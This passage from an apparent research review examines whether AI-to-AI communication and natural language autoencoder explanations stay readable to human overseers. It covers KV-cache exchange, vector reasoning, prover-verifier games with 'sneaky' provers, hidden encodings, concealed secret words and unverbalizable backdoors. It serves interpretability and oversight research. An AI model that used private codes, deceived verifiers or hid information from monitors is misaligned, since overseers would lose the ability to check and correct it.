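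They tested the method on four sets of multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, one of them in Chinese. In the main comparison, both models were very small, with about half a billion parameters each. The table gives the answering model's accuracy, averaged over the four sets.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answering model alone | 37.0% |
| Answering model alone, with extra training | 41.5% |
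| Text message from the other model | 42.6% |
| Cache merged with that of an identical copy | 46.4% |
| Cache merged with that of the other model | 48.0% |

With three different partner models, merging caches beat text by an average of 3.1 to 5.4 points. However, the other model contributed less than this suggests. Merging the answering model's cache with that of its own copy, which had no new knowledge to add, already gave 46.4 percent, and replacing the copy with a different model added only 1.5 points. The fuser had also trained on 500,000 examples, while the model that wrote the text messages had not been trained to write for its partner. Such training might have closed some of the gap.

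The gain in speed is easier to interpret. On one of the tests, the text exchange took 1.6 seconds per question, 1.3 seconds of which the first model spent writing a message of about 80 tokens. Merging the caches instead took 0.09 seconds, and the whole process took less than half a second.

A person checking the cache exchange can read only the question and the final answer. Fu and colleagues suggest that this could improve privacy, because the models reveal less of their content, but it would also hide that content from a supervisor. In some cases the first model misinterpreted the question, which led the second to a wrong answer. If the models had exchanged text, someone could have looked for the mistake in the message.

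#### Teams that think in vectors

Zou and colleagues did something similar with teams of agents, without any training. In one arrangement, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each of the first three agents reasons by feeding its last-layer vector back in as its next input, after a fixed linear map makes the vector resemble an ordinary input. After at most 80 such steps, it passes its KV cache to the next agent, and only the solver writes text.

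Their headline figure, a 14.6 percent improvement in accuracy, is relative to a single model. Compared with teams that exchanged text, the average improvement was 2.8 percent for this arrangement and 4.6 percent for one in which several specialists answer separately and a summarizer combines their answers. The results varied from test to test. On school maths problems, the smallest model did slightly worse with vectors than with text, and a 3.4-point gain on a 30-problem maths competition amounts to one more problem solved. Efficiency improved much more, with vector teams running about four times as fast and generating 71 to 84 percent fewer tokens.

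One possible compromise is for each agent to reason in vectors but pass on text that people can read. Zou and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model. On the school maths problems, the compromise scored 85.5 percent, compared with 93.8 percent for vectors throughout and 92.3 percent for text throughout. It also came last on coding and medical questions. The text passed between agents was only 128 tokens long, which may explain the low scores, but the result doesn't support the idea that agents can switch to readable text at handover with little loss in performance.

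Zou and colleagues offer a different way to inspect the process, a "debug mode" in which each agent also writes a text response from the same context. A person can read this text, but the next agent never sees it. In one maths problem, a doll cost as much as three action figures, and the price of a toy car was given separately. In its text, the refiner wrongly added the car's price to the doll's, and the agents' final answer contained the same mistake.

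The researchers checked 100 such texts by hand. The text was correct for 77 of the 80 problems the agents got right, and contained an error for 18 of the 20 they got wrong. The researchers conclude that debug text is a reliable probe of the vectors. But the text and the vectors come from the same model working on the same problem, so a confusing question is likely to cause errors in both, even if the text is a poor guide to what the vectors contain. A stronger test would be to alter what one agent passes on and check whether the next agent's text reflects the change.

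Any language model can read text, a practical advantage that these scores don't measure. Zou and colleagues' method requires agents with the same layer structure. Fu and colleagues' method works across model families, but they have to train fusers to connect the models, and they describe the effort of connecting many models as an open problem. Work on this problem continues, for example in *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026). If translation between models becomes easy, developers will have one less reason to keep using text.

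### What legibility costs in accuracy

Models that write only text can also lose accuracy when they are trained to be readable, because the training that produces the most correct answers may not produce the solutions that are easiest to follow. Researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) measured the trade-off between accuracy and readability, using models from the GPT-4 family and school-level maths problems. Training a model only to get the right answer raised its accuracy, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Hired reviewers, given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier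 Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The reviewers' accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

The researchers then trained a model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check. The strong model is the prover and the weak one is the verifier, which in the main experiment had used about a thousandth of the prover's computation in pretraining. Training alternates between two stages:

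1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers and solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

Each new verifier trains on the tricks that fooled earlier verifiers, so the sneaky prover has to find new tricks, and its mistakes become subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A third-round sneaky solution multiplied 3 by 5 instead of by 3 to get Shawna's age, then did the rest correctly and gave the father's age as 75 instead of 45.

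By the end of training, reviewers could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as those from before training. The prover's accuracy had improved about half as much as it did with training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 60 percent accuracy for the helpful prover and 80 percent for training on correctness alone.

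The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use machine readers in place of people, since no person took part in the training. But it depended on the verifier's size. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation. When it had as much as the prover, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better training settings might have changed this. If the pattern holds, a machine reader keeps text simple only when it is considerably weaker than the writer. An NLA's reconstructor starts from a language model much like the verbalizer's, so it may put little pressure on the verbalizer to write simply.

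Two further obstacles make the game hard to use for interpreters. The verifier needs problems with known answers, and nobody knows the right answers for most activations. Also, a legible solution has to let a reader check the answer, but it need not describe how the model found it, and people want that description from an interpreter.

#### A separate translator

Part of the loss in accuracy may come from asking one model both to solve a problem and to present the solution clearly. Kirchner and colleagues suggested splitting the work, and Kim and Lee tried it. They trained a small model, the solver, for correctness alone and then froze it. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a verifier could check them, while keeping the same answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translated solutions were right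 56.9 percent of the time.

The ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3 percent in the same study. That is a much larger loss than in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of translation. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the prover in their version of the ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof, which may have hurt its performance. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

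For an interpreter, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as a faithful translation. In this study, a translation is faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. The translator could meet that standard with a neat argument that the solver never used. Separating solving from translating can preserve accuracy, but someone then has to check whether the translation accurately describes the solver's reasoning.

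Recent reasoning models seem to have gained accuracy without a matching gain in legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* gave weaker models increasingly long openings of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. The leading open models did relatively poorly on this measure, across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on maths, science and law-school admission questions.

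### Concepts that have no human word

A translator can only help if a readable version exists. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the physicist Schwartz (2022) argues that often none will. His example is identifying top quarks from the particles they decay into. Neural networks trained on simulated collisions do this better than methods built on physical knowledge. Physicists can extract a few familiar quantities from such a network, but the network always does better than those quantities alone. Schwartz attributes the network's power to the part physicists cannot extract, and he expects that part to grow.

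Schwartz adds that physicists value symmetry partly because it makes the laws of nature easier for people to grasp. Machines may rely on more powerful concepts that people can never understand. Mario Krenn and colleagues had argued in the same journal that a machine that understands something should be able to teach it to a person. Schwartz replies that this is like expecting a person to teach calculus to a cat.

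The network's extra accuracy in the physics example could come from a concept beyond human understanding, or from thousands of small corrections, each easy to understand but together too many to keep in mind. People could still examine the corrections one at a time, or ask which of them mattered in a given case.

#### A word that means something else to machines

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, created new words for a language model and then asked the model what they meant. They added one new token to the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-3-4B and trained only the vector that represents it. The training examples were requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, followed by answers of a certain kind. For one word, all the answers were a single sentence long.

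When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of this word, one of its suggestions was "lack". That seemed wrong, but when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe in this way, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." The effect carried over to Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such a word a machine-only synonym.

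In a wider test, the researchers replaced seven new words with Gemma's descriptions of them and measured how much of the intended change in behaviour remained. A score of 100 percent means the answers changed as much as the training examples called for.

| What the prompt contained | Average score |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| Gemma's longer description of the word | 83% |
| Gemma's best one-word synonym | 39% |

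On average, a description in English did nearly as well as a vector trained for the purpose. This is good evidence that machine-learned concepts can often be translated into English, although these concepts were simple and people had chosen them in advance. One description clearly failed: for a word meant to make Gemma use "like" more often, it scored only 32 percent, compared with 103 percent for the word itself.

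A high score did not guarantee an accurate description, either. Gemma described the word for deliberately incorrect answers as producing incomplete or incoherent answers. Its descriptions scored 127 percent, more than the word itself, but a person reading them would not have learned that the answers were meant to be false.

The example of "lack" also weakens the case for using several independent readers to expose a private code. Nobody trained Gemma and Gemini to communicate with each other, but both respond to the word in a way few people would predict. Google built both models, so similar training data may explain the overlap. Readers from different developers would make a better test.

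#### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person, so it is a good place to look for knowledge that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for such knowledge and tried to teach what they found to four top grandmasters.

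The researchers represented each concept as a direction in the activations of one layer. They looked for the simplest vector (the one with the smallest sum of absolute values) that met the constraints defining the concept. Many of the concepts concerned plans, so the researchers used both the network and the search in which AlphaZero compares possible continuations to find them.

The researchers first filtered for concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They then tested whether another AI system could learn each concept and use it to choose better moves. They turned the concepts that passed both filters into chess puzzles. In one puzzle, most players would capture with a rook and continue an attack on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back so that it can regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

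The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's choices and then tried more. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. The study had only four players, and practice on similar puzzles could account for some of the improvement. Still, the result is evidence that humans can learn at least some knowledge from outside human experience.

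The grandmaster study is weaker evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The second filter removed anything that another AI system could not learn, so the grandmasters never saw the hardest material. They were also among the few people with enough chess knowledge to learn a plan from examples, without a word or rule to describe it. Someone investigating a language model may have no comparable experience.

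### Explanations made for a particular reader

Been Kim, who worked on both the new-word and the AlphaZero studies, has proposed making this kind of teaching a general method. In *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues describe a conversation in which a language model works out what a person already understands and adapts its explanations accordingly. They would measure success by how well the person comes to understand the model, which makes human understanding part of the objective again. This might let people learn unfamiliar concepts gradually instead of relying on a short summary that may not exist.

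The approach relies on a cooperative teacher, and a learner could come away confident in a wrong explanation. Kim and colleagues accept that the approach may sacrifice completeness and is less suitable for high-stakes cases where the model might be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate, because the person's responses are part of the procedure and two people may have very different conversations.

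Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes a more demanding test, which judges explanations mainly by whether they help experts in the relevant field notice mistakes. In one example, a system explains that a model linked a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency because the condition is common at that age. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a group in which iron deficiency looks different, and can reject the inference. An AI agent would then find the source of the error in the model, correct it permanently and check for side effects.

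Barez warns that a system trained to predict a model's behaviour accurately may produce explanations that sound right but don't help experts catch errors. His plan is a research agenda with no results yet. Kirchner and colleagues' experiment with reviewers suggests how one might measure whether explanations help, but it had an answer key. Without one, a doctor reading an explanation could recognize a bad medical assumption but couldn't tell whether the model really made it.

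Explanations optimized to help a machine can sometimes suit people too. In *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), Patrick Fernandes and colleagues optimized explanations so that a "student" model could learn to imitate a "teacher" model from them. The explanations indicated which parts of a text or image had mattered to the teacher's decision. Students learned more from them than from explanations produced by earlier methods. The optimized explanations were also closer to how people would explain the same decisions, according to comparisons with human annotations and a user study.

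That reward did not include people's preferences, so the agreement is evidence that the two aims need not conflict. The format probably helped, because the explainer could only choose how much weight to give each part of an input that people could already see. This left it far less room for a private code than 500 tokens of free text would have.

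## Natural language autoencoders and what keeps them in English

An NLA gives its verbalizer nearly 500 tokens of free text and rewards it for helping the reconstructor, so if machine readers tend to pull explanations away from English, it should happen here. It mostly did not happen in the most direct test so far, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models. People could still read the explanations at the end of training, although the writing had got worse. The researchers credit the warm start and the KL penalty with keeping the explanations readable.

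Several people arrived at the idea separately. Kit Fraser-Taliente devised the method as a fellow at Anthropic. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar architecture in 2023, which they called a Consistency Lens, and Roger later advised the Anthropic project. Chalnev built a closely related method with a different KL penalty at about the same time as Anthropic's team.

### One training step

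Training starts from three copies of one language model. One copy, the target model, stays frozen and supplies the activations, while the other two become the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The researchers record the target model's activations at a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through each Claude model, as it processes a large body of text. They rescale every activation to length 1.

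The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for four or five short passages describing a vector. A language model normally starts by converting each token to a stored vector, called its embedding. At one position in this prompt, the researchers replace the embedding with the activation multiplied by a constant. In open models, the constant is much larger than the length of a typical embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged and reaches the layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer then samples its text randomly, so it can describe the same activation in many ways.

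The reconstructor has only the target model's layers up to the chosen one. It reads the explanation inside its own fixed prompt. A learned linear map plus a constant offset then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

Call the original activation **h**, the explanation *z* and the estimate *R*(*z*). The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

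*L* = average of ‖**h** − *R*(*z*)‖²

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the mean activation **h̄**:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²)

If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7.

Each training step has three parts:

1. The verbalizer writes a group of explanations for each activation in a batch.
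2. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression, with the explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets.
3. The verbalizer takes one step of reinforcement learning, with the reward *r* = −‖**h** − *R*(*z*)‖².

The two updates happen in parallel, and the verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer. For open models, the researchers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each explanation with the others for the same activation. Suppose four explanations give errors of 0.30, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.045. The four explanations then score 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update makes the verbalizer more likely to write the first two and less likely to write the last two.

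These scores apply to whole texts, so if the best explanation happens to contain an odd phrase, the update makes that phrase more likely too, even if it contributed nothing to the score. The reconstructor also learns from whatever the verbalizer currently writes. If the odd phrase appears more often with some activations than with others, the reconstructor can learn to use it as a clue, and after that the phrase raises the reward. A private code could develop this way from phrases that were first sampled by chance.

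The reward does not require the text to be true, either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to identify the activation, the explanation would score just as well without the second claim. It could also score as well with a false second claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

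Šekrst and Geld accept that descriptive words can change the rebuilt activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation, the rebuilt activation changed enough to alter the poem. But the reward depends on whether a word brings the rebuilt activation closer to the original activation, and a false description can do that too.

### The warm start

In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE rose, an outcome the relabelling argument allows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the warm start in response.

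The main difficulty was finding readable explanations to train on. Nobody has activations paired with correct descriptions, so the researchers used summaries as a substitute. They cut off passages of text at random points, recorded the target model's activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe the passage up to that point. They told it to identify the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next, and to end with the role of the last token.

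One passage was about the arrest of officials in sixteenth-century Korea and broke off in the middle of a title, at "Annals of the Jos". Opus wrote that the name "Joseon Dynasty" had to be completed before the sentence could continue. It also described the style as that of a formal historical chronicle and predicted that an account of a cabinet meeting would follow, probably with quotations.

The verbalizer then learned to produce each summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

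Training both halves in the warm start matters because, as in the relabelling example, if the verbalizer alone stops using English, it loses reward only if the reconstructor already relies on English. Without the warm start, the reconstructor has not learned to rebuild activations from English descriptions, so English has little advantage over any other convention.

The verbalizer kept the style of the summaries, short paragraphs with bold headings, throughout reinforcement learning. It may also have kept some of Opus's guesses about what a language model thinks, since Opus wrote the summaries from the text without seeing the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. They tried to limit these by using mostly ordinary text instead of chat transcripts, because a chat gives Opus more opportunity to speculate about an assistant's motives,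 but they did not study the effect carefully.

The explanations became more informative during reinforcement learning. Scores improved on all five tests in which the researchers knew what information an activation should contain, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose from 83 to 86 percent. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training added about the same amount. An NLA trained for ten or a hundred times as long would therefore be under much more pressure to find small improvements, and these experiments provide little evidence about whether its language would stay readable.

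### What the KL penalty allows

A warm start determines where reinforcement learning begins, but it does not stop the verbalizer from moving away afterwards. In Lu and colleagues' translation experiments, the networks' English deteriorated soon after the protection stopped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep some protection throughout reinforcement learning by adding a KL penalty for departing from the warm-started verbalizer.

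For a given activation, let π₀(*z*) be the probability that the warm-started verbalizer writes the text *z*, and let π(*z*) be the current verbalizer's probability. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β · *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the size of the charge. The best possible distribution is

π\*(*z*) = π₀(*z*) · exp(*r*(*z*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π\* into the objective, which then becomes

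β log *Z* − β · *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is fixed and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. Training moves the model towards what RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls a "reward-tilted" version of its starting point.

Now compare a fluent explanation with a garbled one that the warm-started verbalizer was *e*²⁰⁰ times less likely to write. Under the best distribution,

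π\*(garbled) / π\*(fluent) = *e*⁻²⁰⁰ · exp((*r*<sub>garbled</sub> − *r*<sub>fluent</sub>)/β)

The garbled text is more likely only if its reward is higher by more than 200β. A factor of *e*²⁰⁰ over 150 tokens makes each token only about four times less likely on average. Real gibberish would usually be much less likely than that, so it would need a larger reward advantage.

A realistic value of β is 0.01, which Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* when they followed the same recipe with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. At that value, the garbled text would need an advantage of more than 2. The fluent explanations in the earlier example had an average squared error of 0.24, so even a perfect reconstruction would improve the reward by only that much, and the garbled text could not earn the higher reward.

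That calculation uses the raw reward, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group. The rewards for the four explanations in the earlier example had a standard deviation of about 0.045. After GRPO divides by this number, an advantage of 2 corresponds to a difference of only 0.09 in squared error, which a garbled text might achieve. The protection therefore depends on how much the rewards vary as well as on β, so the same β can protect less in one run than in another.

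The penalty is also much better at preventing gibberish than at preventing a misleading word. Suppose the activation comes from a recipe, and the warm-started verbalizer was 1,000 times more likely to write "recipe" than "dogs" at some point in the explanation. Writing "dogs" adds log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 units of divergence. If the rest of the text continues naturally from "dogs", it may add almost nothing more, because the penalty compares each token's probability given the tokens before it. With β at 0.01, the swap increases the total reward if it raises the raw reward by more than about 0.07. Swapping the whole vocabulary would add a far larger penalty, but a few useful swaps might raise the raw reward enough to outweigh theirs.

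Comparing the verbalizer with a fixed starting point does prevent one kind of slow drift. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce texts that the verbalizer samples, so it would never jump directly to a string *e*²⁰⁰ times less likely than normal English. It could get there through many small changes, each of which looked harmless compared with the previous version. But the penalty depends on the total distance from the warm-started verbalizer, so it grows as these changes accumulate.

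### Tests for a hidden encoding

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations carried information outside their ordinary meaning by rewriting them in several ways and giving the new versions to the reconstructor. For example, if the verbalizer had encoded information in the exact wording, a paraphrase would destroy it and the FVE would fall sharply.

| Change to the explanation | Where a code could be hidden | Effect on FVE |
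|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | Choice of words and phrasing | Small drop |
| Shuffle its bullet points | Order of the points | Small drop |
| Translate it into French | English wording and spelling | Small drop |
| Rewrite it to be coherent | Contradictions and stray claims | Large drop |
| Summarise it in two or three sentences | Details throughout the text | Large drop |

The gap between the original and the rewrites that preserved its meaning did not widen during training, which is good evidence against a code in the wording or the order of the points. The French result is particularly useful because translation changes nearly every token, so the reconstructor must have been relying mostly on things that survive translation.

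The two large drops are harder to interpret, and the gap may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that some loss is expected because both changes remove information. A coherent rewrite removes contradictory claims, and a short summary omits most of the detail. But the drops also show that the reconstructor uses material that an editor would discard. If an explanation gives two incompatible accounts of a text, a person has to decide which to believe, while the reconstructor may extract information from the combination. Deleting the same amount of text at random would help show whether the contradictions are especially useful for reconstruction.

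None of these changes would expose a code based on meaning. If the verbalizer consistently wrote "dogs" for recipes, a paraphrase might mention "canines" and the French version would mention "chiens". The reconstructor could still recover the recipe from either, as long as it mapped the word to the same concept. The tests therefore cover one way a pair of models could drift, and provide little evidence about whether the words accurately describe the activation.

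The researchers expect that enough optimisation would eventually cause NLA training to degenerate into hidden encoding, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor are both expressive enough to develop a code. They have not seen this in their own runs. The garbled early runs support their view, since they show that reward can rise while the text is unreadable. But those runs do not show that a pair with a warm start and a KL penalty would develop a code, or how long it would take.

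#### Quoting the input

A verbalizer could also earn a high reward by repeating the text that the target model had just read. Its output would be readable English, but an investigator would learn nothing new from it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some verbatim quotation, but it did not dominate. Explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and many of the activations came from longer passages, so the verbalizer could not copy everything. The researchers suggest that with so little room, describing the model's internal processing may help the reconstructor more than quoting does.

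A reconstructor can reach an FVE above 0.6 from a partial copy of the input, without any interpretation. Bazzani and Mossing built a verbalizer that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its explanations repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the input, compared with 2.8 for their standard NLA. They then trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The 12-position NLA reached about 0.8, so its explanations carried more information than the last 12 tokens did, and its scores on their auditing tests did not suggest that the copying was a major problem.

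### Why the writing got worse

The tests for hidden encoding were reassuring, but the quality of the writing fell steadily throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not find this surprising, because nothing in the reward favours good writing. The KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from its starting style, but training can still worsen the style if doing so improves reconstruction enough.

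Their later explanations show such a trade. In the rhyming example with the carrot and the rabbit, the verbalizer produced overlapping fragments, invented quotations and several versions of the same line. A reader can easily tell that the text is about a humorous poem with a rabbit in it, but has to pick this out from a lot of clutter. The repetition may help the reconstructor, since several inexact versions can indicate a direction more precisely than one clean sentence.

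Part of the decline may have come from using the negative logarithm of the squared error as the reward, rather than the negative squared error itself. The logarithm rewards halving a small error as much as halving a large one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced it after early experiments on Google's Gemma-3-27B, where a few unusually long activations produced very large errors. Once they began rescaling all activations to length 1, the logarithm no longer served that purpose.

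In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower and scores on tests involving chain-of-thought reasoning were slightly lower. But at the same FVE, the writing was substantially better and more coherent. This suggests that better reconstruction doesn't always require writing as bad as the original NLAs produced. In the translation game, Lee and colleagues similarly found that rewards that protected the English also led to better German.

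The KL calculation suggests one possible reason. With plain squared error, no reconstruction could provide the advantage of more than 2 that the garbled text needs when β is 0.01. With a logarithmic reward, the text could gain that advantage by reducing the squared error by a factor of *e*² ≈ 7.4, from 0.24 to just over 0.03. This would raise the FVE from 0.70 to 0.96, which is a large improvement, but smaller departures from good English would need correspondingly smaller improvements. GRPO's rescaling would cancel some of the difference between the two rewards, so this may not be the whole explanation.

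Developers could also reward readability directly, or penalise text that a judge finds confusing. That would add a preference for human-readable text to the objective instead of relying on the habits the verbalizer acquired in its warm start. It would also bring back the problem of what AI judges of legibility measure.

### A version with a different reference

Chalnev's version, described in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, shows how much depends on the details of the penalty. Chalnev used activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B and limited the text to 128 tokens. The warm start used about 50,000 examples, in which the model either answered questions about an activation or predicted the tokens around it. Chalnev then trained the model for 4,000 steps of GRPO, with four descriptions per activation and cosine similarity as the reward.

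Chalnev's KL penalty compared the text with what the original Qwen model would write without seeing the activation or the prompt. This favours text that is plausible in general, so if the activation came from a recipe, the penalty would be no higher for a fluent description of dogs than for a fluent description of the recipe. Anthropic's penalty uses the warm-started verbalizer as its reference. That model is trained to describe the activation, so it should give the description of dogs a lower probability. Both penalties discourage gibberish, but only Anthropic's also discourages irrelevant descriptions.

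The results show that a text can identify an activation well without describing it accurately. Chalnev generated descriptions for 1,000 activations, converted each description back into an activation, and looked for the nearest match among the originals. That match was correct 95.7 percent of the time. Yet one description, for a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, kept the structure of the situation but was about Sarah giving away marbles.

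Chalnev concludes that the training rewards text that puts the reconstructor in a similar internal state, whether or not the text describes what the activation means. The verbalizer can also add its own reasoning. If it infers that the target model is halfway through a maths problem, it might solve the problem while writing the description. As with an activation oracle's answer, a reader then can't tell whether the solution came from the activation or from the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note the same weakness in their NLAs, which can make inferences beyond what an activation contains.

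Chalnev proposes replacing the reconstructor with a different kind of model as one remedy. A reconstructor that starts as a copy of the target responds to the original text much as the target did, so guessing that text is an easy way to earn reward. Another proposed remedy is to continue supervised training on activation questions alongside reinforcement learning. Chalnev expects the choice of questions to matter, because the reconstructor learns to use whatever kind of text the verbalizer starts with, and training then reinforces that kind of text. Whether training favours descriptions or guesses at nearby text would therefore depend on which the warm start taught the verbalizer to produce.

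### The cost of reading activations

Training an NLA means running reinforcement learning on two full language models. For Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours, to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Others have done similar training on open models. For example, ceselder reports in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* that the FVE rose from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps.

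NLAs also take a lot of compute to use. At about 500 tokens per explanation, covering every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for anything much longer than that, so investigators have to choose which parts of a long transcript to cover and may miss something in the rest.

The cost also grows with the number of models to inspect. Developers often make many fine-tuned copies of a model, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training a new verbalizer for each copy would cost more than the audit. The study instead applied existing verbalizers, unchanged, to 12 models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The word appeared in the explanations at 14 to 27 percent of positions. This suggests that an NLA can often still work after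 a modest change to its target model, at least when the hidden information is a single ordinary word.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to save money by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average. Whether this works depends on what the investigator is looking for. Signs that a model had made up a fact appeared throughout the made-up passage, and averaging over more of that passage made them easier to find. Signs of a secret word appeared mainly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging diluted them. Training the NLA on averaged activations recovered some of the lost performance.

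High costs could also make explanations harder to read, because developers who pay for every token have a reason to set tight length limits, and those limits favour text denser than ordinary prose. Averaging reduces the number of explanations without shortening each one, so it avoids this pressure.

### Information that may not fit into words

All these safeguards depend on the verbalizer being able to express what matters in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable", meaning that the model uses it but cannot put it into language. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when a certain trigger appears. A model might be unable to state its trigger even though other interpretability methods can detect it. The verbalizer starts as a copy of that model and could have the same limitation.

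Unlike language drift, this failure could leave the explanations in plain, accurate English but without the one thing an investigator needed. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained, and the score does not show whether the missing part is noise or something important. Information that accounts for only a small share of the variance could still have a large effect on behaviour.

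Chalnev's experiments include a simple example of descriptions omitting information that was present in the activations. When Qwen was about to answer multiplication problems with two-digit answers, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained directly on the activations) identified the first digit of the answer every time. The descriptions contained that digit only 52 percent of the time and never gave the exact answer. They mostly mentioned common numbers such as 5 or 10, whatever the problem was.

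Numbers are easy to write down, so the gap probably arose because training failed to teach the verbalizer to report them, not because language was the obstacle. A second case in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* supports this explanation. At first, descriptions were useless for identifying the language of a text, with 50.7 percent accuracy on a yes-or-no question. After Chalnev added texts in other languages to the training data, accuracy rose to 78.5 percent, still well below the probe's 99.5 percent.

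An NLA can also miss information because it reads the wrong layer. In Anthropic's auditing benchmark, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the target model mentioned the reward-model biases behind the model's hidden motivation. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

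Some evidence suggests that NLAs can express things the target model does not report itself. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, and what an essay writer's first language was. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen did better with NLA explanations of its own activations than with the original text. So a model's failure to state something when asked does not mean that a verbalizer will also fail. But these were ordinary facts with ordinary names, and a backdoor trigger or an unfamiliar concept could be much harder to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not found unverbalizable information to be an obstacle in their audits so far, but an audit that relied on explanations could easily miss what they left out.

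## Whether the words keep their ordinary meaning

To detect a pair of models that uses "dogs" to mean recipes, researchers have to check whether the claims that help the reconstructor are also true. Rewording the explanation does not expose this kind of code.

Denamganaï's relabelling proof showed that no reconstruction score can settle whether the words keep their ordinary meaning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested explanations one claim at a time. Denamganaï (2026) tested whether a reader could use explanations to tell true accounts from false ones.

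### Two tests for a private code

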